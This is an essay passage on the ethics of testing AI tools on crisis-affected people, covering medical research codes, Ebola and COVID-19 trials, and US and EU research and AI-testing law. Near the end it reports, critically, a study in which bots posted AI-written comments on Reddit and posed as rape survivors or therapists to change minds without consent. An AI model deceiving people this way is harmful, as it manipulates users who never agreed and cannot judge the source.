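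One system she discusses is iBorderCtrl, which the European Union funded from 2016 to 2019. An animated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam while software searched their faces for signs of lying. In an early laboratory test with about 30 people, some of whom were told to lie, it judged roughly three in four correctly. That would be far too inaccurate for a border. If 100 of every 10,000 travellers lied, at that accuracy the software would catch 75 of them and wrongly flag 2,475 honest people. Molnar also doubts that such a system could account for trauma or for cultural differences in how people express themselves.

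The developers of iBorderCtrl piloted their lie detector with volunteers in Greece, Hungary and Latvia, so it is an awkward example of testing on people who can't refuse. But a volunteer who lies on instruction has nothing to lose, so her face reveals little about how the software would judge a frightened asylum seeker. To find that out, the developers would have had to test it on asylum seekers, which Molnar opposes. She can reply that no government needs a lie detector at its border, so the missing evidence is no loss. An aid agency can't so easily say the same about a promising diagnostic tool.

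### How innovators reply

Humanitarian innovators acknowledge that their projects fail. Alice Obrecht, whom Sandvik and colleagues quote, wrote in 2016 that some failure is inherent in innovation and that organisations and donors should become less risk-averse and embrace "failing fast". Promoters of medical drones also point to the harm caused by waiting. According to UNICEF, about 10,000 children in Malawi died of HIV-related diseases in 2014, and fewer than half of them were receiving treatment.

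In 2014, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières ran a trial in Papua New Guinea that shows this approach at its most defensible. It tested Matternet's drones as carriers for a tuberculosis programme. The drones were faster than ground transport and local people seemed supportive, but two of the six prototypes disappeared and none could fly further than 28 kilometres. The charity learned this from a small trial, before anyone depended on the service.

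Critics answer that failing fast suits a company whose investors bear the loss. In a camp, the people responsible for a failure are often far away from the people it harms. The critics accept that an agency can learn from failure if it did the necessary research first, but they condemn failures that it could have predicted. Obrecht's article, which tries to separate good failure from bad, suggests that the two sides disagree less than their slogans imply.

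Innovators can add that the sector has begun to write its own rules, such as the Principles for Ethical Humanitarian Innovation from the World Humanitarian Summit. Host governments have also become more involved. Flowminder's *COVID-19* (2020) describes the nonprofit's work on mobility data that year with a directorate in the office of Sierra Leone's president. Flowminder's researchers had earlier called for phone records during the Ebola epidemic. A government's involvement answers the complaint that outsiders were experimenting on the country, but it doesn't mean that the phone subscribers agreed.

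### How much learning the critique allows

Sandvik and colleagues don't oppose all testing. They use "experimentation" both for the careful process by which other industries validate a product and for the careless practice they find in aid, and they want more of the careful kind. They would even accept a faster testing cycle in an emergency, within limits set beforehand. In their Stanford Social Innovation Review essay, they ask for rules modelled on those of medicine, and for research centres that could check whether a new approach suits an unstable environment. On this reading, they condemn only testing without rules, and their position is close to that of people who would permit crisis deployments as regulated research.

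They make two stricter arguments in the same essay. The first is that refusing to take part can mean refusing life-saving help, and that agreements made under such conditions are legally invalid. They call these agreements "contracts of adhesion", but that term normally means take-it-or-leave-it standard forms, which courts often enforce, so the legal point is weaker than it sounds. And if nobody in a disaster can validly agree, rules that require consent would forbid nearly every trial there, including the regulated ones they recommend. The second argument is that harm is not merely a technical question, because a well-run trial can still reinforce the idea that some populations are suitable test subjects. Someone persuaded by this could reject even an approved study in a camp if researchers could answer the same question elsewhere.

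The critique is least helpful where the existing service is also untested. Sandvik and colleagues contrast new tools with "well-known and tested approaches", but a practice can be well known without anyone having tested it. In the invented camp from earlier, nobody knew how many of the neediest households the residents' committees missed until the agency compared them with the model and found that the committees did better. If the model had missed 100 fewer households than the committees, keeping the committees would have left 100 more needy families without the money, and an agency that demanded proof only for the new tool would never have found out.

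The critics can partly answer this by pointing out that residents know who sits on the committee and can argue with them. Many are also used to how it works, so a new kind of mistake may hurt more than a familiar one. That justifies holding the model to a higher standard, but the committees still need scrutiny. Sandvik and colleagues themselves want agencies to judge each intervention against other ways of helping, using clear indicators and evidence of past results. To apply this standard evenly, an agency could let the committees go on choosing, run the model in shadow mode, and send staff to visit households on and off both lists. It would learn which list was more accurate before the model decided anything. The staff would also meet needy families whom the committees had passed over, and the agency would have to decide whether to pay them.

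## The case for treating crisis deployments as regulated research

An ethics committee would have made the agency settle that question before the first visit. A medical trial needs a plan for what staff will do if they find a dangerously ill patient in the control group, and a study of cash aid could have a similar plan for needy families. People who would permit crisis deployments only as regulated research want rules like these for untested systems used in camps. They agree with supporters of iterative deployment that agencies can learn some things only in the field, and with the critics that calling a project innovative doesn't release anyone from a researcher's duties.

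On this view, the usual standard of evidence and researchers' duties to the people they study still apply in full during an emergency. An emergency can also make research obligatory, because otherwise agencies would keep using a tool on thousands of people without finding out whether it works. The view comes from medicine, where doctors have tried to follow such rules in several epidemics, with mixed success.

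### What the medical codes require

*What Makes Clinical Research in Developing Countries Ethical?* (2004), by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, sets out eight principles for studies that rich sponsors run in poor countries. Researchers must work in partnership with the community, ask a question that matters to it, use a valid design, choose participants fairly, keep risks in proportion to benefits, submit to independent review, obtain informed consent, and respect participants during and after the study. A study must satisfy all eight, so obtaining consent doesn't make up for an invalid design.

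The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) applied similar principles to disasters in Guideline 20 of its 2016 ethical guidelines. It holds that research "should form an integral part of disaster response", because so little evidence exists on how to limit the harm disasters do to health. But the research must not unduly hamper relief work, which often depends on the same nurses and vehicles. It must also address the victims' own health needs and be impossible to do outside a disaster. Using refugees to test whether a chatbot gives sound legal advice in Dari would fail that last condition, because lawyers in Berlin could check the advice.

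In *Research in global health emergencies*, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2020), a British advisory body, recommends that nobody should be asked to take part in health research while their basic health needs go unmet. This demanding condition seems to rule out testing diagnostic AI in districts that have lost their clinics, unless services are restored first. The Council says researchers should make firm plans with aid organisations and health ministries so that services are in place before anyone approaches a patient. An agency testing a diagnostic model would therefore have to make sure that patients could get treatment for what the model found.

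CIOMS and the Nuffield Council both respond to the complaint that ethics review takes too long by proposing a faster procedure with the same standards. Committees can screen a generic study plan before any disaster happens, then quickly review the version adapted to a specific disaster. For damage-mapping software, a committee could examine most of the plan years before an earthquake.

The World Medical Association took the same position when it revised the Declaration of Helsinki, its statement of ethics for medical research, in 2024. The 2013 version had no paragraph on public health emergencies (Reiter, 2024). The new version acknowledges that knowledge may be urgently needed and adds that "it remains essential to uphold the ethical principles" of the Declaration, but it doesn't explain how to do so when members of the local ethics committee have fled.

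### Using an untested treatment outside a trial

Doctors sometimes want to give a patient an unproven treatment when no trial is running. In August 2014, during the West African Ebola epidemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) asked a panel whether they could. According to WHO's *Ethical considerations for use of unregistered interventions for Ebola virus disease (EVD)*, the panel agreed that it was ethical under certain conditions, even though nobody yet knew the treatments' effects in people. WHO's *Guidance for Managing Ethical Issues in Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2016) lists seven:

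- No proven treatment exists.
- Nobody can start a clinical study immediately.
- Laboratory or animal data give some support, and a qualified scientific committee judges the balance of risk and benefit favourable.
- The country's authorities and an ethics committee approve.
- Staff have the resources to keep the risks down.
- The patient consents.
- Doctors monitor the results and share them promptly.

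During the COVID-19 pandemic, many doctors used unproven treatments without meeting these conditions. Mastroleo, Upshur and colleagues (2022) revised the rules for WHO, setting out twelve criteria in *Emergency use of unproven clinical interventions outside clinical trials*. The earlier version was based on a patient's right to weigh the risks and a doctor's duty to help. The revision adds the interests of everyone else, because widespread use of an unproven drug can make it impossible to recruit for the trial that would show whether it works. Emergency use must therefore have a time limit and a plan for moving patients into research or ordinary care, and nobody may use it as a pretext for avoiding a feasible trial.

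WHO wrote these rules for drugs and biological products such as plasma. Mastroleo and colleagues think the rules might be adapted for devices but exclude diagnostic tools for now, so no AI system clearly falls under them. An agency could still adopt the conditions, but one of them is that no study can start yet, and an agency could rarely claim that in a long-running camp.

Schaefer (2024) describes the framework as a middle ground between the ethics of treating patients and the ethics of research. The drawback of this position is that doctors must collect data and go through review but, without a control group, may still not learn whether the treatment helped.

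### Why urgency doesn't excuse weak studies

In April 2020, when researchers had already registered hundreds of COVID-19 studies, the philosopher Alex John London and the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman published *Against pandemic research exceptionalism* in the journal Science. They argued against the belief that a crisis justifies exceptions to scientific standards. In extracts quoted in the blog post *Panics, Crises and Health Research Ethics* (2020), they traced this belief to three mistaken assumptions.

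London and Kimmelman dispute the argument that flawed evidence now is better than good evidence later. They argue that small early studies routinely find promising signs that later trials fail to confirm. These false leads draw money and staff to useless treatments and make patients reluctant to join a randomised trial, because they think they already know which treatment is better.

An invented example shows how easily this could happen with AI. Suppose ten agencies each pilot the same chatbot with 200 people, and it seriously harms 1% of users. Each agency would expect two cases but has a 13% chance of seeing none, so the chance that at least one of the ten sees none is about 76%. That agency can truthfully report that it saw no serious harm, and other agencies will probably hear about it. A single study of all 2,000 people would expect 20 cases and would almost certainly find some, if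 staff followed up with everyone.

Another assumption is that randomising patients conflicts with a doctor's duty to care for them. London and Kimmelman answer this with the idea of equipoise, discussed below. The last assumption is that researchers are free to study what they like, however they like. London and Kimmelman argue that health workers and governments rely on research to make decisions about other people's lives, so researchers must organise it to serve those decisions. They ask for studies that are important, rigorously designed, honestly analysed, fully and promptly reported, and feasible.

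In practice, treating crisis deployments as regulated research means running fewer, larger studies. *COVID-19 Treatments* (Simmons, 2020) reports advice that sponsors test several treatments side by side under one "master protocol", and that doctors join such a trial instead of running small studies with no control group. Aid agencies could test rival chatbots this way, though they would have to share results that might embarrass them in front of donors.

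The argument is convincing about bad studies, but it may overstate how much the emergency is to blame. Kimmelman told Contagion, a medical news outlet, that he had expected the usual faults of clinical research to get worse in the pandemic, and that he was struck by how readily people excused them. Lipworth, Kerridge and colleagues (2023) likewise conclude that the failures began before COVID-19 and will outlast it. If so, telling aid agencies to follow normal standards won't be enough where those standards are low for testing software.

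### Equipoise

A doctor is supposed to give each patient the best treatment available. Assigning treatments at random seems to breach that duty unless nobody knows which one is best. This uncertainty is called equipoise. In 1987, the philosopher Benjamin Freedman introduced the term "clinical equipoise" for real uncertainty among experts as a group. Under his definition, a doctor with a strong hunch about which treatment is better may still take part in a trial if informed colleagues disagree with her.

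Equipoise protects participants because nobody enters a group that experts already know to be worse off. It also requires the trial to stop once one option is clearly better, because researchers can then no longer assign participants at random. An independent board reviews the results as they come in to check for this.

Equipoise requires enough evidence for experts to disagree about which option is better. An agency that knows only what a model's sales brochure says doesn't have that evidence. A drug reaches equipoise after laboratory and animal tests suggest it might work. For AI, tests on old cases and a period in shadow mode could serve the same purpose. In the invented camp described earlier, such results might have left experts divided between the model and the residents' committees, and it would then have been fair to assign blocks to one or the other at random. Once the committees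 had done better, an agency could not justify repeating the test in a similar camp without some reason to expect a different result.

The ethics of a trial depend heavily on what counts as an available alternative. In the African AZT trials, researchers used a placebo because the women enrolled could not get the longer course of AZT where they lived. An agency could use the same reasoning to compare a diagnostic model with an unstaffed clinic, but equipoise between those two is a poor defence if the same money could have paid for a nurse.

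### The trials in the Ebola epidemics

The dispute over randomised trials was fiercest in late 2014, when Ebola was killing up to 70% of patients in parts of West Africa and no treatment had proved effective. Clement Adebamowo and colleagues argued in The Lancet that at such death rates it would be wrong to give half the patients only the usual care, and that families who already distrusted the clinics would not accept it. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration replied in the New England Journal of Medicine that experimental drugs might do harm, and that care with fluids and salts was improving. Without a control group, nobody could tell whether patients survived because of a drug or because of better care.

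The French-led JIKI trial tried to avoid the problem. From December 2014, researchers at four centres in Guinea gave favipiravir, an influenza drug, to every patient who agreed to take part, and compared death rates with those expected from earlier records. Among 55 adults and adolescents who arrived with less virus in their blood, 20% died, against an expected 30%. Among 44 with more virus, 91% died, against an expected 85%. The first result looks encouraging but is uncertain, because with so few patients the true death rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 12% to 32%. Even a clearer gap might have come from better nursing rather than the drug. The team concluded that favipiravir was unlikely to help the sickest patients and deserved further study in the others.

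ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies, did get a randomised trial, but too late. Two American aid workers had recovered after receiving it in the summer of 2014. The trial, PREVAIL II, began the following March and planned to enrol 200 patients, but stopped at 72 because the Ebola epidemic was ending. Of those given ZMapp as well as usual care, 8 of 36 (22%) died, compared with 13 of 35 (37%) given usual care alone. The researchers estimated a 91% probability that ZMapp was better, below the 97.5% threshold they had set in advance, so the trial did not settle whether it worked.

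A vaccine trial in Guinea succeeded in the same waning epidemic because it recruited people around each new case. Whenever someone fell ill with Ebola, the team listed that person's contacts and the contacts' own contacts, and called the group a ring. They then chose at random whether to offer the whole ring the vaccine at once or 21 days later. Across 98 rings, the team found 16 cases among people whose vaccination was delayed and none among those vaccinated immediately, counting from the tenth day to leave out people already infected. In July 2015, on the advice of an independent board, the researchers ended the delays. Delaying the vaccine for some rings also eased the moral objection, since nobody had to go without it permanently.

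When Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018, doctors first gave experimental drugs under WHO's emergency-use framework. By November they had replaced this with a randomised trial called PALM. It compared four drugs, so every patient received a possible treatment. The trial measured the other three against ZMapp, which had the best evidence at the time. About 50% of patients given ZMapp died, as did 53% of those given remdesivir, compared with 35% of those given the antibody mAb114 and 34% of those given REGN-EB3, another antibody treatment. The researchers stopped using ZMapp and remdesivir in August 2019, after enrolling 681 people in a war zone where attacks had interrupted work at two treatment centres.

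PALM shows that a rigorous trial can be run during an armed conflict, despite claims to the contrary. It also shows how far a comparison with past patients can mislead. Among patients given ZMapp, 22% died in the West African epidemic and 50% died in PALM. That gap is larger than the difference between the best and worst drugs in PALM, and anyone who had judged mAb114 against the West African figures would have wrongly concluded that it was worse than ZMapp. An agency makes the same kind of comparison when it introduces a chatbot and compares the number of complaints with last year's total.

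The trial showed that two drugs were better than ZMapp, but it had no group on usual care alone, so it could not show how ZMapp compared with no drug.

### Convalescent plasma for COVID-19

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection, and it contains their antibodies. Mastroleo and colleagues recount that WHO strongly recommended using it for COVID-19 in randomised trials. Where that was impossible, WHO wanted doctors to treat patients under the same protocol as an existing trial, so that others could compare the results. As a last resort, doctors should record what happened and store blood samples.

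In the United States, uncontrolled use overtook the trials. From April 2020, a national programme led by the Mayo Clinic gave plasma to more than 90,000 hospital patients, none of them randomised. An early analysis of about 35,000 found that 8.7% of those treated within three days of diagnosis died within a week of the transfusion, compared with 11.9% of those treated later. In August the Food and Drug Administration authorised emergency use. But the programme had no untreated patients for comparison, and patients treated early may have differed from those treated later in ways that affected their survival.

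The British RECOVERY trial randomised 11,558 hospital patients to plasma or usual care alone. After 28 days, 24% of each group had died. The trial showed that plasma did not reduce deaths among people in hospital, using about an eighth as many patients as the American programme had treated. Within a hundred days of enrolling its first patient in March 2020, RECOVERY had also shown that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, cut deaths among patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%.

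The American programme did produce some good safety evidence. Among its first 20,000 patients, fewer than 1% had a serious reaction to the transfusion itself. Doctors could recognise these reactions without a control group because they followed quickly and looked unlike COVID-19, but they would have needed one to detect that the treatment made pneumonia slightly worse. Some harms from AI deployments are likely to be similarly hard to detect. Staff will notice when a chatbot invents a clinic, but if a diagnostic model slightly raises the number of deaths from malaria, they won't be able to tell which deaths it caused.

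A randomised trial's result also applies only to the conditions it tested. In a smaller Argentine trial, older people who received plasma rich in antibodies within three days of their first symptoms were about half as likely to develop severe breathing problems. RECOVERY's patients were already in hospital, so both results can be right.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug stays the same after its trial, but a supplier may replace the model behind a chatbot, so the results of a year-long trial could be about software that is no longer available.

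Medicine has met this problem with influenza vaccines, whose makers change the strains almost every year. Regulators rely on earlier trials and checks of the new version instead of requiring a new trial each time of whether the vaccine prevents illness. Medicine also uses adaptive platform trials, which can add and drop treatments as they run. According to WHO's *Health Ethics & Governance*, these played an important part in research on COVID-19. An agency could likewise freeze one version of a model for a trial, then compare each major update with it. The checks are the weak point, because nobody knows how a model's score on a test set relates to harm in a camp, while vaccine researchers have some idea how antibody levels relate to protection.

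AI often acts through staff, too. A nurse can ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and her habits change as she gets used to the tool. The result of surgery also depends on who operates and how often they have done the operation, but surgeons still run trials. In a 2002 American trial, researchers randomly assigned 180 patients with arthritic knees to keyhole surgery or to a sham operation in which the surgeon only made the cuts. The real surgery relieved pain no better than the sham. Surgeons had been performing it for years because patients said they felt better afterwards.

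Mastroleo and colleagues define an intervention to include the dose, the schedule and the people it is for, so aspirin for a headache and aspirin to prevent a heart attack are two different interventions. By that reasoning, researchers should test the model together with its instructions, the language it works in, staff training and the rule for when a human takes over, rather than the model alone. A result for that whole arrangement is useful even if nobody can say how much of it the software contributed.

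Some systems affect people who never use them. If a selection model moves one household onto a fixed list of recipients, another drops off, so comparing the two households would count the same payment twice. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole groups, as the Ebola vaccine team did with rings. Mexico's Progresa programme did the same in 1998, when it began paying cash to poor families in 320 randomly chosen villages and made 186 others wait well over a year. Trials like these need more people, because people in one village or clinic tend to resemble one another and each extra person adds less information. With 40 patients per clinic and a modest correlation of 0.05 between patients in the same clinic, a trial needs almost three times as many patients as one that randomises individuals, and many agencies don't have enough clinics for that.

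Finally, AI has no equivalent of a drug's dose, which researchers start low in a few volunteers and increase until harm appears. One refugee may ask a chatbot a single question and another may consult it every night for a month. Researchers can still compare everyone who was offered the chatbot with everyone who wasn't, as they do with health education campaigns. They can also start small by limiting what the tool may do, for instance by letting it give opening hours before advice on asylum claims.

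Together, these differences make trials larger, shorter-lived and harder to interpret, though none makes a trial impossible. The bigger difference is in enforcement. Drug companies have to run trials before they can sell a drug, whereas few aid agencies need anyone's permission to launch a chatbot. Ethics committees can reject only the studies submitted to them, and an agency that describes its rollout as a service improvement may never submit it.

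## When a deployment counts as research

An agency that deploys an AI system without consulting an ethics committee breaks research rules only if the deployment counts as research. A deployment can both provide a service and teach the developer something. Supporters of iterative deployment tend to see it as mainly a service, while people who want regulated research see it as mainly a study. Laws differ on what counts as research, and many crisis deployments don't count under any of them.

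### Aiming to help and aiming to learn

The usual starting point is *The Belmont Report* (1979), which a national commission wrote for the US health department. The commission had in mind abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, whose researchers kept effective treatment from poor black men to avoid interrupting the study.

The Belmont Report separated practice from research by purpose. Practice is "designed solely to enhance the well-being" of a patient or client and has a reasonable expectation of success, while research is designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A nurse who gives a child a malaria drug to cure him is practising medicine. If she alternates between two drugs from one child to the next to find out which is better, she is doing research, even though she hopes to cure them all.

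Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, call this a "segregation model" because it treats research and practice as mutually exclusive. The commission knew that the two often happen together, and its rule was that a committee should review an activity if it contains any element of research.

Most crisis deployments combine service and research. An agency may offer refugees a chatbot both to answer their questions and to learn whether to offer it in other countries. In their Stanford Social Innovation Review essay, McDonald, Sandvik and Jacobsen argue that this is why the medical distinction blurs in aid work. Commercial releases also serve both purposes. A company sells a model because customers want it, then studies their use and applies what it learns to the next model. The more weight a company such as OpenAI puts on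 what it learns from deployment, the less credibly it can claim that a release is only a service.

The commission left two reasons a deployment might fall outside its rules. It pointed out that a treatment such as vaccination can benefit other people and still be practice, so a lesson learned by accident doesn't turn a service into research. It also declined to make policy on "social experimentation", whose problems it thought might differ from those of medicine. Using a model to choose which families receive cash is closer to a social experiment than to a medical one.

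Some deployments fit neither definition. McDonald and his co-authors say aid agencies cannot judge whether they have a reasonable expectation of success with a new tool, so using one is not clearly practice. If the agency also has no plan to learn from the tool, using it isn't research either. The company that ranked a whole camp's households and counted only complaints was in this position until it quoted the number of complaints to its next customer. The commission said that in medicine, a new procedure isn't research merely because nobody has tested it, but that doctors should make radically new procedures the object of formal research early on. It made medical practice committees responsible for insisting on this, and few aid agencies have a similar committee.

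### The Common Rule

The commission's distinction became part of US law through the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal departments share. In HHS's *§ 46.102 Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), research is a "systematic investigation", including testing and evaluation, designed to produce or contribute to generalisable knowledge. A human subject is a living person from whom a researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Changing someone's surroundings for research purposes counts as intervening.

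An activity can meet both definitions and still fall outside the rule. *§ 431.101. To what does this policy apply?*, the Social Security Administration's version of the text, covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates, including research abroad. A charity that studies a chatbot in Kenya with a US government grant must therefore follow the rule. If a company pays for the same study itself, it usually does not have to, unless the institution running the study has promised the government to apply the rule.

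Four things an agency or its supplier might do in a camp show how the definitions work.

In **routine monitoring**, staff log outages and wrong answers so that they can repair the service. The University of Illinois' *Quality Improvement/Quality Assurance (QI/QA)* explains that the federal rules don't apply when the only purposes are to introduce a practice that improves care and to collect data on it for clinical, practical or administrative use. The university thinks the same reasoning can extend to schools and community services. But it less clearly applies to monitoring an untested chatbot, because the examples in HHS guidance all involve practices that people already trust, such as a procedure known to reduce prescription errors.

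A separate exemption covers public health surveillance, including work that keeps a health authority informed during a disaster. A ministry, or a contractor acting for it, could use a new model to look for cholera outbreaks without doing research in the legal sense. The exemption covers only what the authority needs for that purpose, so it would not include a study of whether the model is good enough to sell to other ministries.

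A **quality improvement study** evaluates a change in routine service. Suppose a clinic introduces a diagnostic model and compares patients' recoveries before and after. Under HHS guidance, such a project may be research if the clinic introduces an untested intervention and collects patient outcomes partly to establish scientific evidence of how well it works. By this test, studying a proven hand-washing checklist is quality improvement, but studying an untested diagnostic model is probably also research. Plans to publish don't settle the question, because people publish accounts of ordinary service changes, and a project can be research even if nobody intends to publish it.

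Suppose a company sends half of a camp's users to one version of its chatbot and half to another, then counts how many reach the right office. This test is systematic, and it changes what users see. The company can argue that the knowledge isn't generalisable if it only wants to pick a version for this camp, but not if it wants to learn how to design chatbots for displaced people. Since the same data serve both purposes, whether the test counts as research depends on what the company says it intended, and a privately funded company may never have to state its intention.

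A second definition of research applies to medical products. The US Food and Drug Administration defines research as any experiment that involves a test article, such as a drug or device, and a human subject, according to Marshall University's summary of its rules. The company need not be seeking generalisable knowledge or spending public money. If the software is a medical device and the company wants to use the results to get it approved in the US, an ethics committee must approve the trial, wherever the patients live.

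**Reusing crisis conversations.** The supplier keeps refugees' conversations and uses them to train a model that it sells to insurers in Europe. Under the HHS guidance, this work involves no human subjects if the engineers cannot readily tell who the refugees were and nobody conducted the conversations for research. Removing names may be enough to meet that standard formally, but a message about one family's flight from a particular village can still identify them.

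According to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a draft of the US health privacy rule defined generalisable knowledge as health knowledge that applies to people outside the population an organisation serves. A model trained on refugees' conversations about health and then sold to European insurers would clearly have fit this definition. HHS dropped the definition from the final rule, which left "generalizable" without a meaning that would settle such disputes.

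These rules are therefore unlikely to bind the organizations most likely to run AI in a camp. Privately funded companies, foundations and charities mostly fall outside the Common Rule, and UN agencies have legal immunities. The host country may have its own research law, but its officials could apply it only if they learned of the deployment and regarded it as research.

### What the EU requires

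European Union law puts less weight on what a developer intends. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the AI Act in its current form. The Act has strict rules for uses on a "high-risk" list and for some regulated products, though few crisis tools are clearly high-risk. It also distinguishes tests done before a product goes on the market from what happens afterwards.

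| Tool | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that tells refugees about services | Not on the list, though users must know they are talking to an AI |
| Model that ranks households for cash | High-risk if it decides on essential public benefits for a public authority, but not if a charity gives away its own money |
| Damage maps from satellite images | High-risk only if their purpose is to set priorities for rescue teams |
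| Model that sorts emergency calls or emergency patients | High-risk |
| Diagnostic tool | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment |

The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, as well as laboratory testing before launch. It expressly denies the second exemption to tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows a developer to test a high-risk system on real people before launch, outside an official test programme, only if it meets a list of conditions. The main ones are:

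- The developer sends a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
- The test lasts no more than six months. The developer can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- Participants give informed consent under Article 61. The developer must tell them what the test is for, how long it will last, how to have a decision reversed, and that they can refuse or leave without suffering for it.
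- People who are vulnerable because of age or disability receive appropriate protection.
- Qualified staff oversee the test, and they can reverse or disregard whatever the system recommends.

Developers must also report serious incidents, and suspend the test if they can't immediately reduce the danger. They are liable for any damage under ordinary liability law.

These conditions are stricter than anything the Common Rule imposes on a privately funded company, but they have gaps that matter in a crisis. An adult refugee without a disability isn't in the group that gets special protection, even if she depends on the agency running the test. The reversibility requirement works well for a cash payment, which an agency can make late, but poorly for an ambulance sent to the wrong street. Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must have no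 negative effect on participants, and the police must delete the participants' data. Lie detectors used by border officials, like those iBorderCtrl piloted, are listed as high-risk but not banned.

Article 60 also does little to improve the quality of the evidence. Developers must describe their methods, but the article does not require a control group. Any ethics review required by other laws still applies, but the article does not add one. Developers must register their tests in an EU database, but only the authorities can see the entries unless the developer agrees to make them public, so an aid agency choosing a tool might never find out that an earlier test went badly.

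Article 60 requires users' consent for tests before launch, but it no longer applies once the product is on the market. The developer of a high-risk system must then collect data on its performance for as long as people use it, and the Act doesn't require their consent for this. So EU law treats learning from users after launch as part of looking after a product rather than as a test.

### The emergency exception

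Normally a developer must complete an assessment showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it or putting it to use. Under Article 46, a national authority can allow a particular system to be used before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the requirements.

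In the most urgent cases, Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets police and civil protection authorities use a system before they have authorisation, as long as they request it during or soon after use. For example, if an earthquake overwhelms a city's emergency line, the civil protection service could switch on a new model to sort the calls. If the authority then refuses authorisation, the service must stop at once and discard all the results and outputs. This protects people from decisions based on a system that should not have been running. Read literally, it also requires the service to destroy the record of which calls the model got wrong. The World Health Organization's rules for unproven treatments require doctors to monitor and share results, but Article 46 contains no such duty. Charities cannot use a system before it is authorised, because Article 46 gives that power only to public authorities.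 Medical devices have separate emergency exceptions.

### Dates and borders

The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Articles 46, 60 and 61 have applied since August 2. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains that real-world testing was previously open only to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used. The amended Article 60 also covers certain regulated products, including medical devices, whose existing rules on clinical studies still apply.

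The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The delay gives companies a reason to launch a system rather than test it first. Until December 2027, a company that wants to try out a benefits model on real applicants needs an approved plan and the applicants' consent, while a company that launches one needs neither and doesn't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. If it launches before the deadline and doesn't significantly change the design, it can also put off meeting those requirements until August 2, 2030, when systems meant for public authorities must comply whether or not the design has changed.

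Little of this helps people in camps outside Europe. The Act applies to organisations based in the EU that use AI, so a French charity working in Chad appears to be within its scope. But the testing plan under Article 60 goes to the authority of the member state where the test takes place, and Chad is not a member state. A developer that supplies a system only for use in Chad hasn't put it on the EU market either. By contrast, an American charity testing a high-risk system in a Greek camp would have to comply. So might a company whose software screens refugees in Jordan for resettlement in Germany, because German officials would use the output. EU privacy law applies to the French charity's work in Chad and limits what it can do with people's data, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether the tool is safe.

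### Are AI releases unreviewed experiments?

A psychologist at an American university normally needs an ethics committee's approval to study how ten people respond to a chatbot, but in 2023 OpenAI could release a new model to more than 100 million people and learn from their conversations without such approval. Few users could say what they had agreed to. Some critics conclude that large AI releases are unreviewed human-subjects research on an enormous scale. Companies collect the data systematically and use them to build general-purpose systems, which is close to the Common Rule's definition of research.

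AI researchers often don't think of the people affected by a deployment as research subjects. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) note that when people rate a model's answers to help train it, the field treats them as a "training signal". The paper argues that AI safety researchers study people too little, not that they break the rules for doing so. But this attitude helps explain why a company might change what millions of people read without anyone there asking whether the change was an experiment on them.

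The argument mostly fails as a claim about American law, because the companies pay for the work themselves. It is stronger as a moral claim, because who paid for the work makes no difference to the person exposed to the risk. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which University of Zurich researchers posted about 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum to see whether they changed people's minds. Some of the bots posed as rape survivors or therapists, and nobody in the forum had consented. Moderators and Reddit officials condemned the study. If an American company had done the same on its own platform with its own money, the Common Rule would not have applied, but its users would have been just as deceived.

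The main reply is that full review would cover most ordinary product development. Online shops often compare two layouts to learn how customers behave. If each comparison needed a committee and signed consent, but releasing a new layout to everybody needed neither, many companies would skip the comparison and learn nothing. Meyer's work on the A/B illusion suggests that the public might even prefer a release without a comparison.

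The American rules have never required full review for everything, though this is a good argument against doing so. According to HHS guidance, one committee member can review many kinds of minimal-risk study. The committee can also waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare, the study would be impracticable without it, and participants receive any relevant information afterwards. These provisions would easily cover a comparison of two button colours, but not one of two ways of deciding which families get food.

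Review would not catch everything either. If a new version of a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 1,000 people has about a 1% chance of including a case. Releasing it to 100 million people would seriously harm about 1,000 of them. So a committee could require the trial and still approve the release. Supporters of iterative deployment are right that developers have to keep watching for harms this rare after launch.

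### Letting the duties follow the risk

A rule could depend on what might happen to the person, whatever the developer's purpose. Sen and colleagues borrow from medical challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Because these researchers expose people to danger, they must show that no safer method would answer the question, keep the risk as low as possible, consider bystanders, and consult the public more when the risk is greater. Sen and colleagues offer these duties as a starting point for rules on online research.

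An aid agency could apply the same idea to everything it launches. It would ask how badly a mistake could hurt someone, whether staff could undo it, whether the person could get help elsewhere, and whether anybody has tested the tool in similar conditions. A chatbot that gives clinic opening hours would need a quick check. One that advises on asylum claims would need independent review before launch and a way to find people it had misled, whether the agency called it a pilot, an innovation or a service. This rule would have covered the company that counted complaints, which a rule based on intention might not cover.

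The difficulty is that someone, usually the developer, has to judge the risk before there is much evidence. The EU already relies on developers' judgment to some extent. A company can conclude that its system isn't high-risk despite being on the list of high-risk uses, then register the system and proceed.

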